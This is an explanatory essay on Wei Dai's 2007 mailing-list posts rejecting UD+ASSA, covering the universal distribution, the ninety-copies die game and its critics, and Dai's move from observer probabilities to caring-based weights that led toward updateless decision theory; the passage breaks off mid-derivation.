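# Wei Dai's "against UD+ASSA" posts and the road to updateless decision theory

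## What UD+ASSA says and why it appealed

On 26 September 2007 Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer best known for b-money, an early proposal for digital cash, sent two short posts to a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007) and *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), he explained why he had moved away from UD+ASSA, a theory he had worked out on the same list. The theory tells you which of all the observers that exist you should expect to be. Dai replaced it with an approach in which an agent considers the outcomes it cares about and ignores the odds of being any particular observer. People still read the posts, partly because UD+ASSA kept attracting people after Dai had left it, and partly because his replacement led to updateless decision theory, the account of rational choice he published in 2009.

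Dai had founded the list, known to its members as the everything-list. In the invitation, *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, sent on 15 January 1998, he asked some opening questions, such as what the set of all possible universes is, what a reasonable probability distribution is for the universe he was in, and whether, before looking, we should expect infinitely many observers. He suggested reading papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on the Doomsday argument; the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who imagined a single short program computing every computable universe; and the physicist Max Tegmark, who proposed that every mathematical structure exists physically.

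The ordinary concept of probability doesn't fit this setting well. A gambler who gives a die a one-in-six chance of landing on six normally means that only one of six outcomes will happen and nobody knows which. If every possible universe exists, all six happen, each to somebody with the gambler's memories. Copying a mind raises the same problem within a single universe. Suppose a machine scans you, runs two copies, and shows one a red light and the other a green one. You would still like to know which colour to expect, even though you know everything that will happen.

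A theory that says how likely you are to be each observer needs a rule for weighting them. The obvious rule is to treat yourself as equally likely to be any of them, but Dai (1999) pointed out in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations* that this fails if there are infinitely many observers. The probabilities should add up to one, but they add up to infinity if each observer has the same positive probability and to zero if each has none. The rule therefore has to give some observers more weight than others.

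### The two halves and how they fit

An observer-moment is one observer's experience at one instant, including memories. Hal Finney, a list member whose *Summary of UDASSA* is the plainest account of the theory, arrived at the concept by dividing the stream of experience into units so short that nothing perceptibly changes within one. Measure is the weight that a universe, an outcome or an observer-moment carries, assuming they all exist. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. There are infinitely many different ones, much as there are many programming languages.

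Choose one such machine, call it U, and feed it random bits from a coin. The chance that the tosses spell out one particular program of n bits is 2^−n. The universal distribution (the "UD" of the name) assigns to any object x, written as a string of bits, the total chance that the machine outputs it:

m(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over all programs p for which U(p) = x

Here |p| is the length of p in bits. By convention no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than one. Standish (1999), in *White Rabbits, Measure and Max*, illustrated the exponent by treating every description as an infinite string in which only the first n bits matter and the rest are "don't care" values. A three-bit description then covers an eighth of all strings and a ten-bit description about a thousandth. Every additional bit halves the weight, so the shortest program for x usually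 contributes most of the sum, and m(x) is roughly 2 to the power of minus that program's length.

Finney traced the distribution to Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin. Solomonoff had used it to predict the next item in a stream of data. It appealed to Finney because it is "dominant", meaning that switching to a different universal machine changes no object's weight by more than a constant factor. This holds because a program for one machine will run on the other if you put a fixed translator in front of it. Finney thought the distribution might be the only natural choice. But the size of the constant is unknown, and doubt about how much the guarantee is worth became one of Dai's reasons for giving up UD+ASSA.

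The distribution assigns weights but doesn't by itself determine what anyone should believe. The Absolute Self-Selection Assumption, or ASSA, connects the two by having you reason as if your present observer-moment were a random draw from all observer-moments, in proportion to their measure. A rival on the list, the Relative Self-Selection Assumption, weighs only the possible successors of your present moment, and so applies to what you will experience next. *Re: Many Pasts? Not according to QM* (Standish, 2005) reproduces a message in which Jesse Mazer compared observer-moments to tanks pumping water into one another. In his analogy, the absolute weight is the amount of water in a tank, and the relative weights are the shares of its outflow.

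A human experience would take an enormous number of bits to write out directly, but a short program might still produce it. Finney strongly suspected that most of our measure comes from programs with two parts. One part generates a universe by running its laws from its starting state, and the other locates the observer in that universe. Both parts can be short even when the observer's experience is very intricate. Nobody can settle this conjecture by calculation, because no algorithm computes the universal distribution exactly.

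Suppose observer-moment A lives in a universe that takes 100 bits to generate, and another 50 bits locate A within it. Observer-moment B needs 110 bits for its universe and 60 for its location. If these are the shortest programs for each, A's measure is about 2^−150 and B's is about 2^−170, a ratio of 2^20. Under the ASSA, you are therefore about a million times more likely to be A than B. Ten bits of the difference come from the simpler laws of A's universe and ten from A's easier location, and both kinds of bits count equally.

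Fifty locating bits single out one place among 2^50 equal ones, so the factor of 2^−50 is the fraction of the universe that A takes up. An exact copy of A in the same universe roughly doubles A's measure, because a second program then outputs the same string. Finney explicitly accepted that copies count, "even exact copies", and Dai's thought experiment in part 1 depends on this.

From the start, UD+ASSA had trouble explaining why you are not the number 3. Tables and integers are bit strings too, and 3 has a very short program and therefore a high measure. Finney's answer was to compare measures only among objects about as complex as ourselves. That is sensible, but the restriction doesn't follow from the formula.

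### January 1999, and a name in 2005

The theory came out of an argument about which physical systems have experiences. In *consciousness based on information or computation?* (14 January 1999), Dai imagined one computer running an AI program while a second merely copies the first one's state after every operation. The second computer doubles the measure of the experience if consciousness depends on information, but adds nothing to it if consciousness depends on computation. A day later Dai was leaning towards information, because nobody had formally defined when a physical system "instantiates" a computation. Mallah (1999), in *The implementation problem*, quoted the remark and replied that it is just as hard to define when a system contains the right information.

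Without such a definition, minds turn up everywhere. A program that only counts will eventually write out every finite pattern, including one that exactly matches your brain, and a counting program is about as short as programs get. So perhaps you are most likely a by-product of counting. On 30 January, Finney (1999), in *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, summarised Dai's solution, which is to add the information needed to locate the mind to the information needed to create it. A short counting program can produce your brain state, but locating that state in the output takes about as many bits as writing it out. Finney applied the same reasoning to a vat of water, in which some tiny subset of the molecular collisions always happens to match the firing of his neurons. Picking out that subset would take something like a complete simulation of his brain, so the vat contributes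 almost nothing to his experience. This approach replaces the question of whether a system is conscious with the question of how much it contributes to a given mind.

Finney had some doubts about this. He wrote that experience seems to be internal and that a string of bits "doesn't 'know' whether it is surrounded by noise", so he questioned why a mind should get less weight because it is hard to find. He answered that anyone who already gives more weight to short programs has little reason to object to giving more weight to output that is easy to find.

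Credit for the first statement of the theory usually goes to a message Dai sent to this thread on 21 January 1999. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* describes it only as the post where Dai "seems" to propose the theory. The date fits, because Dai was still stuck on instantiation on the 15th and Finney was restating the solution by the 30th.

The two men differed early on about what the theory was for. In a passage quoted in Finney's reply of 27 January 1999, Dai compared it to a hand of cards. He said that once you can see your cards, the distribution they came from doesn't help you play, but it does help explain why you hold them. Finney objected that he lived in a rich country while most people were poor, and asked what kind of explanation a random draw could give for that. Replying under the same subject line, Dai (1999) admitted that he was atypical too, but said he could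 have been far more so. For example, he could have been a mind formed for an instant out of bouncing air molecules.

The name came later. Bostrom had introduced the list to the term "SSA", for the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from a set of observers, and members soon split over its absolute and relative versions. In July 2000 Jacques Mallah described two "long-opposed camps", calling the absolute one "correct" and the relative one "idiotic". Standish (2000) replied more diplomatically, in *Re: PhD-thesis on Observational Selection Effects*, that the two rules suit different questions. Finney combined the labels "UD" and "ASSA" on 10 July 2005 in *UD + ASSA* (2005), after Bruno Marchal had asked members to set out their favourite version of the "everything exists" idea. People now often write the name as one word, UDASSA. According to Rice's wiki page *UDASSA*,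 Paul Christiano, later a well-known AI alignment researcher, came up with the same theory in 2011 and called his idea "exactly the same" when he learned of Dai's version.

### What it seemed to explain

*What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?* (Nelson, 2007), written a month after Dai disowned the theory, is the best list of its attractions. It puts the lawfulness of the universe first. If every universe exists, then some have behaved exactly like ours up to now and are about to stop doing so. Nelson described three kinds of universe, all consistent with everything anybody had seen by late October 2007. In the first, the known laws of physics continue. In the second, they hold until 1 November 2007, when completely different laws take over. In the third, the universe is a uniform gas, and our orderly surroundings are a chance fluctuation about to dissolve. Infinitely many people live in each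 kind, so counting them doesn't explain why everybody assumes they live in the first.

UD+ASSA gives a quantitative answer. If a universe changes its laws, its program has to contain the date of the change and the new laws, and each extra bit halves the measure. The gas has very simple laws, so its program is short, but locating one particular freak fluctuation in it takes an enormous number of bits. A universe that goes on as before needs relatively few bits for both the program and the location. Nelson called this the best solution he had seen and was surprised that it did not draw more interest as a "proto-science".

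The Doomsday argument was next on the list. Suppose that about 100 billion humans have lived so far, and compare a future in which the final total is 200 billion with one in which it is 200 trillion. If you are a random human, your chance of being among the first 100 billion is one half in the small future and one in 2,000 in the large one. Being among them therefore favours the small future, and an early end, by a factor of a thousand. The argument depends on the premise that you are equally likely to be any human, which UD+ASSA drops. Nelson suggested that a short search program can find you more easily than a typical individual in the middle of a Galactic Empire, so you have at least a little more measure. If picking out one of the empire's 2^40 citizens takes forty extra bits, the whole empire has no more measure than one person whom the program can find without those bits.

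Nelson gave the same reply to a version of the puzzle set in an infinite universe, where the empire already exists an immense distance away and the question is why you were not born there. He also applied it to the simulation argument, which Bostrom made famous. On that argument, advanced civilisations could run so many simulations of people like us that we are probably in one. A program that finds one simulation among all the computations around it is longer than a program that finds you on an uncrowded planet, so the simulated person has less measure.

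Nelson wrote only that the theory "may help" with these puzzles, and his caution was justified, because Finney had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same theory. *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (Finney 2005) lists eight predictions. Some are mild, such as that the laws of physics should fit into a fairly simple computer program. Another is that the future should not hold vastly more people than are alive today, which is the Doomsday conclusion. The two men seem to have had different locating programs in mind. If the program finds you by searching for something distinctive, it has to be longer when you are part of a larger crowd. If it uses coordinates in space and time, its length depends on the size of the universe and not on how many people are in it. A trillion people then have a trillion times the measure of one, and the Doomsday argument applies again. Which sort of program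 is shorter depends on details that nobody knows.

Finney also reported a conflict with physics, and credited Dai for the point. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe branches at every quantum event, so locating an observer means specifying an enormous series of branchings. Observers in such a universe therefore get almost no measure. Finney thought the least unattractive solution was that many-worlds is false and quantum randomness comes from a short pseudo-random program, which would make our universe deterministic.

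Nelson himself raised two points against UD+ASSA. First, an ordinary Turing machine computes events one after another, so he would have expected some trace of that order in what we observe, but the universe looks the same in every direction. He took this as evidence, though not proof, that UD+ASSA is wrong or that the underlying machine is of some other kind. His second point was about how the theory might lead people to act. If being easy to find increases your measure, you might spend resources on building a unique arrow that points at yourself, an example Nelson credited to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Dai replied in the thread that he did not find the example especially devastating. The theory might imply that you should prefer to have such an arrow, other things being equal, but the resources could well do more good elsewhere, and it was unclear how much measure an arrow would add.

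## The argument against self-sampling: the die and the ninety copies

In part 1, Dai argued only against the ASSA, the sampling rule, and left the universal distribution for part 2. His argument uses a game in which a mad scientist has scanned your brain, destroying it, and now runs you as a program on a computer. You have no hope of getting out, but he will support your spouse and children financially if you win. He throws a fair ten-sided die, numbered 0 to 9, and you have to say whether it landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 more copies of you before you answer. The simulations are identical and deterministic, so every version of you gives the same answer, including those in universes where the die landed on another number.

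Treat the ten results as ten universes of equal weight, all of which exist. The universe with the 0 contains 91 of you and the other nine contain one each, which makes 100. If every copy has the same measure, the ASSA makes you equally likely to be any of them, and the probability that you are in the universe with the 0 is

91 / (91 + 9) = 0.91

With n of you in that universe, the probability is n/(n + 9). This is one tenth when n is 1, as for any fair ten-sided die. It reaches one half at n = 9 and exceeds it for larger n. By making enough copies, the scientist can bring the probability as close to 1 as he likes without tampering with the die.

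A prisoner who bets on the more likely result will therefore say "yes". Dai would say "no", because his family then gets the money in nine universes out of ten rather than one. The number of copies makes no difference, since the scientist supports the family once per universe however many prisoners gave the winning answer. Dai pointed out that he had reached this choice without using probabilities. He compared the outcomes he cared about, which did not include his own measure.

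He also explained why the ASSA seems right to us. Nobody has ever been able to copy a mind, so in an ordinary bet on a die there is one of you in each of the ten universes. The die shows a 0 in one of them, and that universe holds a tenth of your observer-moments. Your own measure is strictly proportional to the measure of the outcomes, so you can reason with either. In the scientist's game the two are no longer proportional, because the universe with the 0 is still only a tenth of the outcomes but holds 91% of the observer-moments.

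### The replies on the list

Stathis Papaioannou answered within the hour that the game was lopsided, because the scientist copies you but not your family. The problem would change if he copied them too, or if you wanted a reward for yourself. If every copy who answers correctly gets an hour of music, "yes" gives music to 91 copies and "no" to nine, so anyone who goes by total enjoyment will say "yes", as the ASSA recommends. Papaioannou had made a similar argument to Finney in 2005, when he wrote that the relative measure of your next moment is all that matters about copies "from a selfish viewpoint".

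Dai did not reply to Papaioannou in the thread, but Dai's method handles the selfish game. You now care about the copies' experiences, so you count those, and get 91 for "yes" and nine for "no". Papaioannou had found a case where the two methods agree, which doesn't support the ASSA in the case where they disagree. Even the selfish answer depends on a value judgement. If you think that 91 identical hours of music are no better than one, "yes" gives you one such hour in one universe and "no" gives you one in each of nine, so you should say "no".

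Finney first suggested using a biased coin to make the two ways of reasoning conflict more sharply. Dai explained that the die already works as a coin with a 90% bias, since nine of its ten outcomes are not 0. Finney also asked why the copies had to be identical and deterministic. Dai said he didn't want to deal with what the scientist should do if the copies gave different answers.

Finney's main objection came out of that second question. If the copies run for hours or days after the copying, they become 91 different people, and he found it compelling that you are then probably in the larger group. But you would still say "no", for your family's sake. People would therefore ignore the skewed probability even in a case where most of them accept it, so ignoring it in Dai's game is no evidence against it there. Dai agreed with everything except the conclusion. If we end up ignoring the probability,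 he wrote, "why bother?" He argued that we can always choose correctly by looking at the measures of the outcomes, and he could not see why this made the thought experiment flawed rather than the ASSA.

Finney's objection was better than Dai allowed. If you would say "no" whether or not you believed the 0.91 probability, your saying "no" can't show that the probability is wrong. Dai's reply is also sound, but it supports only the weaker claim that the probability is useless for this choice, not that it is mistaken.

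The next day Youness Ayaita agreed with Dai and generalised the point. On Ayaita's view, the ASSA and its rival, the relative self-sampling assumption, both address the question "What will I experience next?", which we often ask, for example before making a measurement. Other questions, such as what will happen to somebody else, lead to other measures over observer-moments, and no absolute measure has to cover them all. Ayaita called this "general rationality". It still uses self-sampling for the first question, whereas Dai wanted to drop self-sampling altogether.

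The thread then moved on to the Doomsday argument, which another member put forward as a new thought experiment. By 30 September, Mazer, Papaioannou and Standish were discussing whether the argument is compatible with quantum immortality, the idea that you should expect to live indefinitely because some branch of the universe always contains a surviving version of you.

### Whether copying raises measure

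Dai later reposted both parts on the discussion forum LessWrong, in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, and a commenter there asked where the 0.91 came from. Under the universal distribution, a program that locates one of 91 exact copies needs log₂ 91, or about 6.5, extra bits to specify which one. Each copy then has about 1/91 of the single prisoner's measure, so the 91 together have no more than he had alone. The probability of a 0 stays at 0.1, so UD+ASSA also recommends "no". The commenter wondered whether Dai had meant the example to apply to the ASSA without the universal distribution.

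On Finney's account, by contrast, each exact copy counts in full, because an observer-moment's measure grows with the share of the universe's resources it uses. The 91 copies together then have 91 times the measure of one, so the figure of 0.91 still holds.

As with the Doomsday argument, the answer depends on whether the program finds you by a search or by coordinates. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher*, applied this to copying. In a universe of one human and an immense number of paperclips, a search for anything that isn't a paperclip finds the human. If the human is duplicated, the search needs another bit to pick out one of the two. With coordinates, the duplicate is a second location, and specifying either location takes no extra bit. In that case, if a coin toss decided whether to duplicate you, you should think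 it two-thirds likely that you had been duplicated.

The post itself is an attempt to show that anyone whose copies split a fixed measure can be talked into a loss. A powerful being called Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to copy you. If measure splits, you have a 50% chance of being the uncopied person and a 25% chance of being each copy. Omega then offers three trades in chocolate bars:

| Trade | Uncopied you | Copy that will die | Copy that will survive |
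|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shooting | +2 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Before the shooting | 0 | +1 | −0.5 |
| After the shooting | −2 | already dead | +2.1 |
| Total | 0 | −0.9 | −0.3 |

The first two trades look good at those odds. Omega then shoots one copy. With only one left, the argument goes, you no longer need the extra bit, so the odds return to 50-50 and the third trade looks good too. Nobody has gained from the three trades, and both copies have lost. Commenters found the mistake in the last step. Being alive is evidence that you are the uncopied person, because one of the copies is dead. Taking that into account gives you a two-thirds chance of being the uncopied person, so you would turn down the third trade. Another commenter objected that the game relies on unstated assumptions about why these agents care what happens to other copies, which is close to Dai's complaint.

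*Solomonoff Induction and Sleeping Beauty*, also on LessWrong, argues that copies add weight after all. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, an experimenter puts you to sleep and tosses a coin. In this version, you wake only on Monday if the coin lands tails, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands heads, with no memory of the first waking. "Tails" is enough to identify one waking, since it implies Monday, and "Tuesday" identifies another, since it implies heads. Identifying the third, Monday after heads, takes both facts and so an extra bit, but they can be stated in either order, which gives twice as many programs. The three wakings therefore get equal weight, and the probability of tails is one third. This works only if the machine can interpret "Tuesday" before it has the result of the toss, and the post doesn't prove that the argument extends to larger numbers of observers.

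Since nobody can compute the universal distribution, neither 0.91 nor 0.1 is established. But Dai's argument works if the scientist raises your measure enough in the universe with the 0, whether by copying you or by other means. If he multiplies that measure by k, the probability of a 0 becomes k/(k + 9), and any k above 9 brings back the conflict. On Finney's account, he could do this by running your program on a larger share of the universe's matter.

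### Whether the ASSA is false or only unnecessary

Some commenters on Dai's repost thought that 0.91 could be a correct belief and "no" could still be the right answer. One said that you only have to remember that your family gets paid once per universe, not once per copy. If the support is worth V and each copy gets an equal share of the credit, "yes" is worth 0.91 × V/91, or 0.01V, and "no" is worth 0.09 × V, or 0.09V. The ratio is nine to one in favour of "no", as in Dai's count.

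Another commenter distinguished the 10% chance that 0 is a good answer to commit to from the 91% chance that you will see a 0. Your family, who haven't been copied, should also put the chance of a 0 at 10%. If you bet on 0, most of your measure ends up in universes where your family benefits, but only a minority of everyone else's measure does. The commenter admitted that giving different people different probabilities for the same throw "paints a very alien picture of reality", but didn't think anything ruled it out.

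The game does not show that the ASSA "doesn't hold up" once minds can be copied, as Dai concluded. If the scientist let every copy look at the die afterwards, 91 of the 100 would see a 0, as the ASSA would have led the prisoner to expect. The game does show that you can't always bet on whatever the ASSA makes likelier, and that you can choose without it if you know what each answer will bring about. So this decision doesn't require the ASSA, but the rule could still be true. Armstrong (2011) later claimed more generally that once you have fully specified the decision problem, a few principles settle the variants of Sleeping Beauty and many similar puzzles. The game also doesn't affect the other use people had for the ASSA, which was to explain why we find ourselves in a lawful universe.

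### The 2002 version

Dai had already presented much of this argument five years earlier and then withdrawn it. In *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, Dai (2002) argued against the SSA, Bostrom's original sampling rule. In his example, four copies of one person, A1, A2, B1 and B2, have to guess the millionth binary digit of pi. The two As see the correct digit and the two Bs see the wrong one, but none of them knows which copy he is. A correct guess gives A1, B1 or B2 a very pleasant experience, E1, but gives A2 a slightly less pleasant one, E2. If all four guess the digit they see, the As win, and A1 gets E1 while A2 gets E2. If all four guess the opposite, the Bs win and both get E1.

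With a quarter chance of being each copy, the first policy is worth ¼U(E1) + ¼U(E2) and the second is worth ½U(E1), where U is the value of an experience. The second is always higher. But Dai thought a rational person could prefer variety, and value one E1 and one E2 above two E1s. He proposed that you consider yourself to be all four copies at once and compare the whole collections of experiences. The SSA would then be an approximation, useful when the values of separate experiences add up.

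Finney replied that they have to add up. He argued that no rational person would swap a certain E1 for an even chance of E1 or E2, and that copies who never interact are like mutually exclusive alternatives. Standish objected that variety is only worth having if you remember the first experience during the second. Dai answered Finney that theory can tell us what happens in other branches of the universe, and that this knowledge can change what we value in our own. He had also noticed that the rewards could be prizes the copies win for the original person instead of experiences, and that person might well want a television and a stereo more than two televisions. This version already has the main feature of the 2007 game, a reward that goes to somebody the scientist doesn't copy.

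Dai retracted the claim in a postscript on 27 June 2002. On 15 July, in *SSA and game theory*, Dai (2002) explained that he had forgotten that the copies were several people whose decisions interact. His simplified example has two copies, A and B, who don't know which they are and who win prizes for the original. A wins a good television with option 1 and a worse one with option 2. B wins a stereo with option 1 and the good television with option 2. The naive calculation favours option 2, because either television is worth more than a stereo on its own. But if you expect the other copy to choose option 1, choosing it yourself wins the good television and a stereo, the best combination. Both choosing option 1 is therefore a Nash equilibrium (neither copy gains by switching alone), and the copies can coordinate on it.

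Dai now also thought that "consider yourself both" gave wrong answers when the players want different things. In his Amnesiac Prisoner's Dilemma, two players have forgotten which of them they are. Each gets one year in prison if both cooperate and five if both defect. If only one defects, he gets three months and the other gets ten years. Someone who identified with both players would cooperate, which Dai found counterintuitive. Under the SSA and game theory, a player who expects the other to cooperate does better by defecting, whichever player he is.

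The 2007 game avoids both difficulties of the earlier one. It doesn't depend on a taste for variety, since anyone who wants to support a family would rather do so in nine universes than in one. And because the copies are deterministic and must answer alike, none of them has to wonder what the others will do. The same condition would have simplified the game with the televisions and the stereo. If both copies must choose alike, option 1 is worth ½U(television and stereo) + ½U(television and stereo), which equals U(television and stereo) whatever probabilities replace the halves. The value of option 2 simplifies in the same way, so the probability of being A or B doesn't affect the choice.

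## The argument against a single correct measure, and caring in place of probability

In part 2, Dai argued first against the universal distribution and then against the idea that any measure could be correct for everyone. The argument has four steps.

### The choice of machine

Each of the infinitely many universal Turing machines has its own universal distribution. If one of these distributions is the objective measure, something must make its machine uniquely suitable. Dai wrote that we don't even know what a justification for choosing one machine would look like.

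The usual defence is the guarantee that appealed to Finney, known as the invariance theorem. If a translator of c bits lets machine U run machine V's programs, each program gets c bits longer, so for every object x,

m_U(x) ≥ 2^−c × m_V(x)

A translator in the other direction gives V a similar guarantee, but the factor 2^c can be large.

A 20-bit constant, about two and a half characters of ordinary text, allows a measure to change by a factor of 2^20, or 1,048,576. In the earlier example, observer-moments A and B have measures of about 2^−150 and 2^−170. If the translators are 20 bits long in both directions, the theorem allows a change of machine to reduce A's measure to 2^−170 and raise B's to 2^−150. You would then be about a million times more likely to be B than A, instead of a million times more likely to be A than B.

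Defenders reply that evidence eventually makes up for a bad choice of machine. You lose at most about c bits of predictive accuracy in total, so people who start with different machines come to agree if they observe enough. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi (2026) objected that nobody has unlimited evidence. On some convoluted machine, "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing next door" is a very short program. If a friend who uses that machine puts the chance that Bigfoot is next door at 50%, you want a reason to disagree before you check.

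UD+ASSA has a worse problem, because evidence cannot separate two hypotheses that predict the same observations. If you could be on a planet or in a perfect simulation of one, your choice of universal Turing machine sets the ratio between the two hypotheses' weights, and no observation changes it. Nelson had hoped the theory would help with this sort of question.

If you allow only simple machines, with short translators between them, you need a way to tell which machines are simple, but the universal distribution was supposed to define simplicity. If you instead choose a machine on which the known laws of physics have a short description, you are using evidence to choose the weights you were meant to have before seeing any.

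Every machine gives at least a weak preference for short programs. The weights can't add up to more than one, so at most a thousand programs can have a weight of a thousandth or more, and every program beyond some length must weigh less than that. The same is true for any other threshold. But this holds for every way of spreading weight over infinitely many programs, including one that prefers longer programs up to a billion bits, so it gives no reason to choose one machine over another.

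Dai returned to the problem in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). Starting weights should express total ignorance, but anyone examining a universal distribution could work out which machine it came from. "Where did that information come from?" Dai asked. Evolution may have built useful expectations into our genes, but if evolution works like a learner, it needed starting weights too. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* suggests that complexity itself may be subjective, since nobody seems able to define it without choosing a machine.

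### Universes that no program can produce

Dai's second step is that computation covers only a small part of mathematics. The standard example of a problem outside it is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do this in every case. If some program H could, you could write another program that gives H its own code as input and then does the opposite of what H predicts.

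An oracle machine is a Turing machine with a black box attached that answers such questions. Even with the box, it can't solve the halting problem for machines that have the same box. That takes a stronger box, but machines with the stronger box have a harder halting problem, and so on without end. Dai had learned about oracle machines in a class, but only realised how little of mathematics is computable when he read a textbook by Hartley Rogers.

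If all possible universes exist, it is hard to see why the uncomputable ones wouldn't. Dai's argument requires only that we can't be sure they don't exist. We then have to allow for them in our decisions, so we need a measure that gives them some weight.

Dai (2005) had already given an example of this in *is induction unformalizable?*. In it, aliens tell us that some laws of physics are uncomputable, and offer to sell us boxes that solve the halting problem, at one question per hour. They give us a free sample, and our best scientists can't find any evidence that it doesn't work as claimed. Someone who gives weight only to computable universes can never believe the aliens, however many tests the box passes.

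Dai ended part 2 by warning that if we program UD+ASSA into an AI, it may be "forever stuck with the idea that non-computable phenomenon can't exist", whatever it observes. Bruno Marchal, who roughly agreed with the rest, found this warning mysterious. He replied that even Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is enough to understand that uncomputable things must exist. This doesn't address Dai's concern, because an AI could prove theorems about oracles and still give no weight to the possibility that the box on the table is one.

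Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a better reply two years later, after Dai (2009) repeated the complaint on another mailing list in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. Yudkowsky said that the universal distribution is meant to do as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities, and that this doesn't require the universe to be computable. If your own reasoning is computable, the mixture includes it, even when you are reasoning about uncomputable things. Dai agreed that a computable human who came to believe in uncomputable physics couldn't use that belief to beat the distribution in a prediction game.

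Dai then looked for a game that a predictor using the universal distribution would lose. Suppose a being with an oracle works out which digit, 0 or 1, the predictor will guess next and always produces the other one, so the predictor is wrong every time. A trivial program that always guesses 0 is right whenever the predictor guesses 1, which Dai argued happens infinitely often, so the program wins by an unlimited margin. Yudkowsky objected to counting wrong guesses. If you score the predictor's probabilities instead, they should move ever closer to 50-50, and its total loss compared with any computable rival stays finite.

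Yudkowsky was right about that score, and his reply greatly weakens the warning. An AI using the universal distribution could learn to predict the aliens' box about as well as any computable predictor. But UD+ASSA was also a theory of what exists, and predicting well doesn't show that uncomputable universes deserve no weight. Dai also pointed out that people can bet on probabilities and payoffs that they can define but not compute, and Yudkowsky's guarantee doesn't cover those bets.

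### A measure from set theory

Dai's third step was to try a replacement, the "set theoretic universal measure", which gives more weight to sets with shorter descriptions in a formal set theory. This covers far more of mathematics, but there are many formal set theories, so you again have to choose. We also can't be sure that every possible structure is a set. Dai's example of one that isn't was a device that can decide the truth of any statement of set theory.

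The 2009 thread has a more general argument, a variant of which Dai had put forward in 2005. It resembles Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest integer not definable in" some small number of words seems to define that very integer. Some extremely small numbers have short names, such as 1/3↑↑↑3, where 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes more than seven trillion levels high. For any proposed universal distribution P, we can therefore describe in one sentence the first object to which P gives less weight than that number. A measure that favours short descriptions should give this object a reasonable weight, but P gives it almost none.

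The ordinary universal distribution avoids this problem because it counts only programs, and no short program can find the object, but a measure that counts every description does not. Abram Demski, who had prompted the thread, suspected that the phrase picking out the object was ill-defined, as it would be in many treatments of paradoxes about truth. Dai replied that the phrase is well defined for any well-defined P, though perhaps only in a richer language than P's own. If he was right, then for any proposed measure, someone with a richer language can describe an object that the measure undervalues.

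### Caring, in 2007 and in 2001

The fourth step is that we no longer need an objective measure, although nothing so far proves that there isn't one. The ASSA needed a measure to sample from, but Dai thought part 1 had ruled out the ASSA. A decision depends on the weights of the outcomes it affects, and Dai proposed that these weights express how much you care about each outcome. Different people can then have different weights without any of them being mistaken. The choice of machine is no longer a problem, because nobody expects what you care about to follow from logic.

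This wasn't new. Dai (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, imagined two universes, A with measure 0.9 and B with measure 0.1, that are identical until an experiment comes out differently in each. You can bet $10 at even odds on A's result. The standard calculation is

0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8

so you should take the bet. But someone who cares only about B would turn it down, and Dai saw nothing irrational in that. The next day Dai proposed that all possible universes exist and that there is no objective measure. The measure is part of your utility function, and is "an arbitrary and subjective choice".

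Finney objected that measure determines what you are likely to experience, and that caring about something else doesn't change this. In a single universe, he argued, a person who cared only about what happened in the 10% case would usually be worse off. Dai replied that such people would die out in a single universe, but that if every universe exists, they do very well in the ones they care about, while Finney does badly there. Finney agreed that there was some symmetry, but thought it broke down because each of us is more likely to find ourselves in a high-measure world.

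Finney also imagined running two simulated worlds on a computer. Changing a number labelled "measure" would not affect the people inside, but if you ran one world nine times as often, they might be more likely to experience that world. Dai answered that they wouldn't notice the extra runs either, and that it wasn't obvious why they should care nine times as much about that world. He added that people write wills and set up foundations whose effects they will never see.

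So Dai had the main idea of step 4 almost six years before part 2. In 2001, though, he was still willing to grant that measure might govern experience, and argued only that we can care about other things. The die game gave him a case where following the probability of your own experience leads to a choice most people would reject. This shows that the connection between measure and experience doesn't determine what we should do, though it doesn't refute Finney.

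### Nelson's questions

In October 2007, Nelson got Dai to apply the idea to the lawfulness of the universe. Nelson described three universes: one where the known laws continue, one where they change on 1 November, and one of uniform gas in which our surroundings are a chance fluctuation. Nelson wanted to know the odds of living in the first. "Forget the 'odds'", Dai wrote, arguing that you live in all three and should consider what your choices do in each. Dai would act as if only the first existed, because he cared very little about the others, which he considered too arbitrary or random.

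Nelson had also said that anyone who won the lottery every day would look for an explanation other than luck, and Dai agreed. Some universes contain a daily winner because somebody rigged the lottery, and others contain one by chance. The rigged ones are simpler, so Dai would care more about them and would try to find out who was responsible. No simpler universe contains a special reason for a single win, so a one-time winner has no comparable grounds for asking "why me?"

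Nelson then pointed out that the gas universe is simple. UD+ASSA gives us little measure there only because it also counts the bits needed to locate us. Dai first answered that our decisions have no consequences in the gas, so it doesn't matter whether we care about it. But Nelson had defined the fluctuation to last until 1 November, which left a few days for consequences. Dai then answered that the region he could affect there was too complex, and its measure too small, for him to care much about it.

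That answer works only by bringing back the locating bits from UD+ASSA, which Dai now counted for the region an action affects instead of for the person acting. This change matters in the die game, but here the two theories give the same result for much the same reason.

Nelson asked whether caring was simply another name for odds. Dai said the two were "almost isomorphic", meaning that they had almost the same structure, and gave two exceptions. One was the die game. The other was a set of preferences about fruit in two universes, both of which exist:

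| Rank | Universe A | Universe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | apple | orange |
| 2 | orange | apple |
| 3 | apple | apple |
| 4 (worst) | orange | orange |

Dai saw nothing irrational in this. You might like variety, and slightly prefer to have the apple in A. But standard decision theory values a plan by a sum, P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B), and no such sum can produce this ranking. To see why, let a and b be the two weights, and let U_A and U_B be the values of each fruit in each universe. Ranks 1 and 3 both have an apple in A, so preferring the first requires

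a·U_A(apple) + b·U_B(orange) > a·U_A(apple) + b·U_B(apple)

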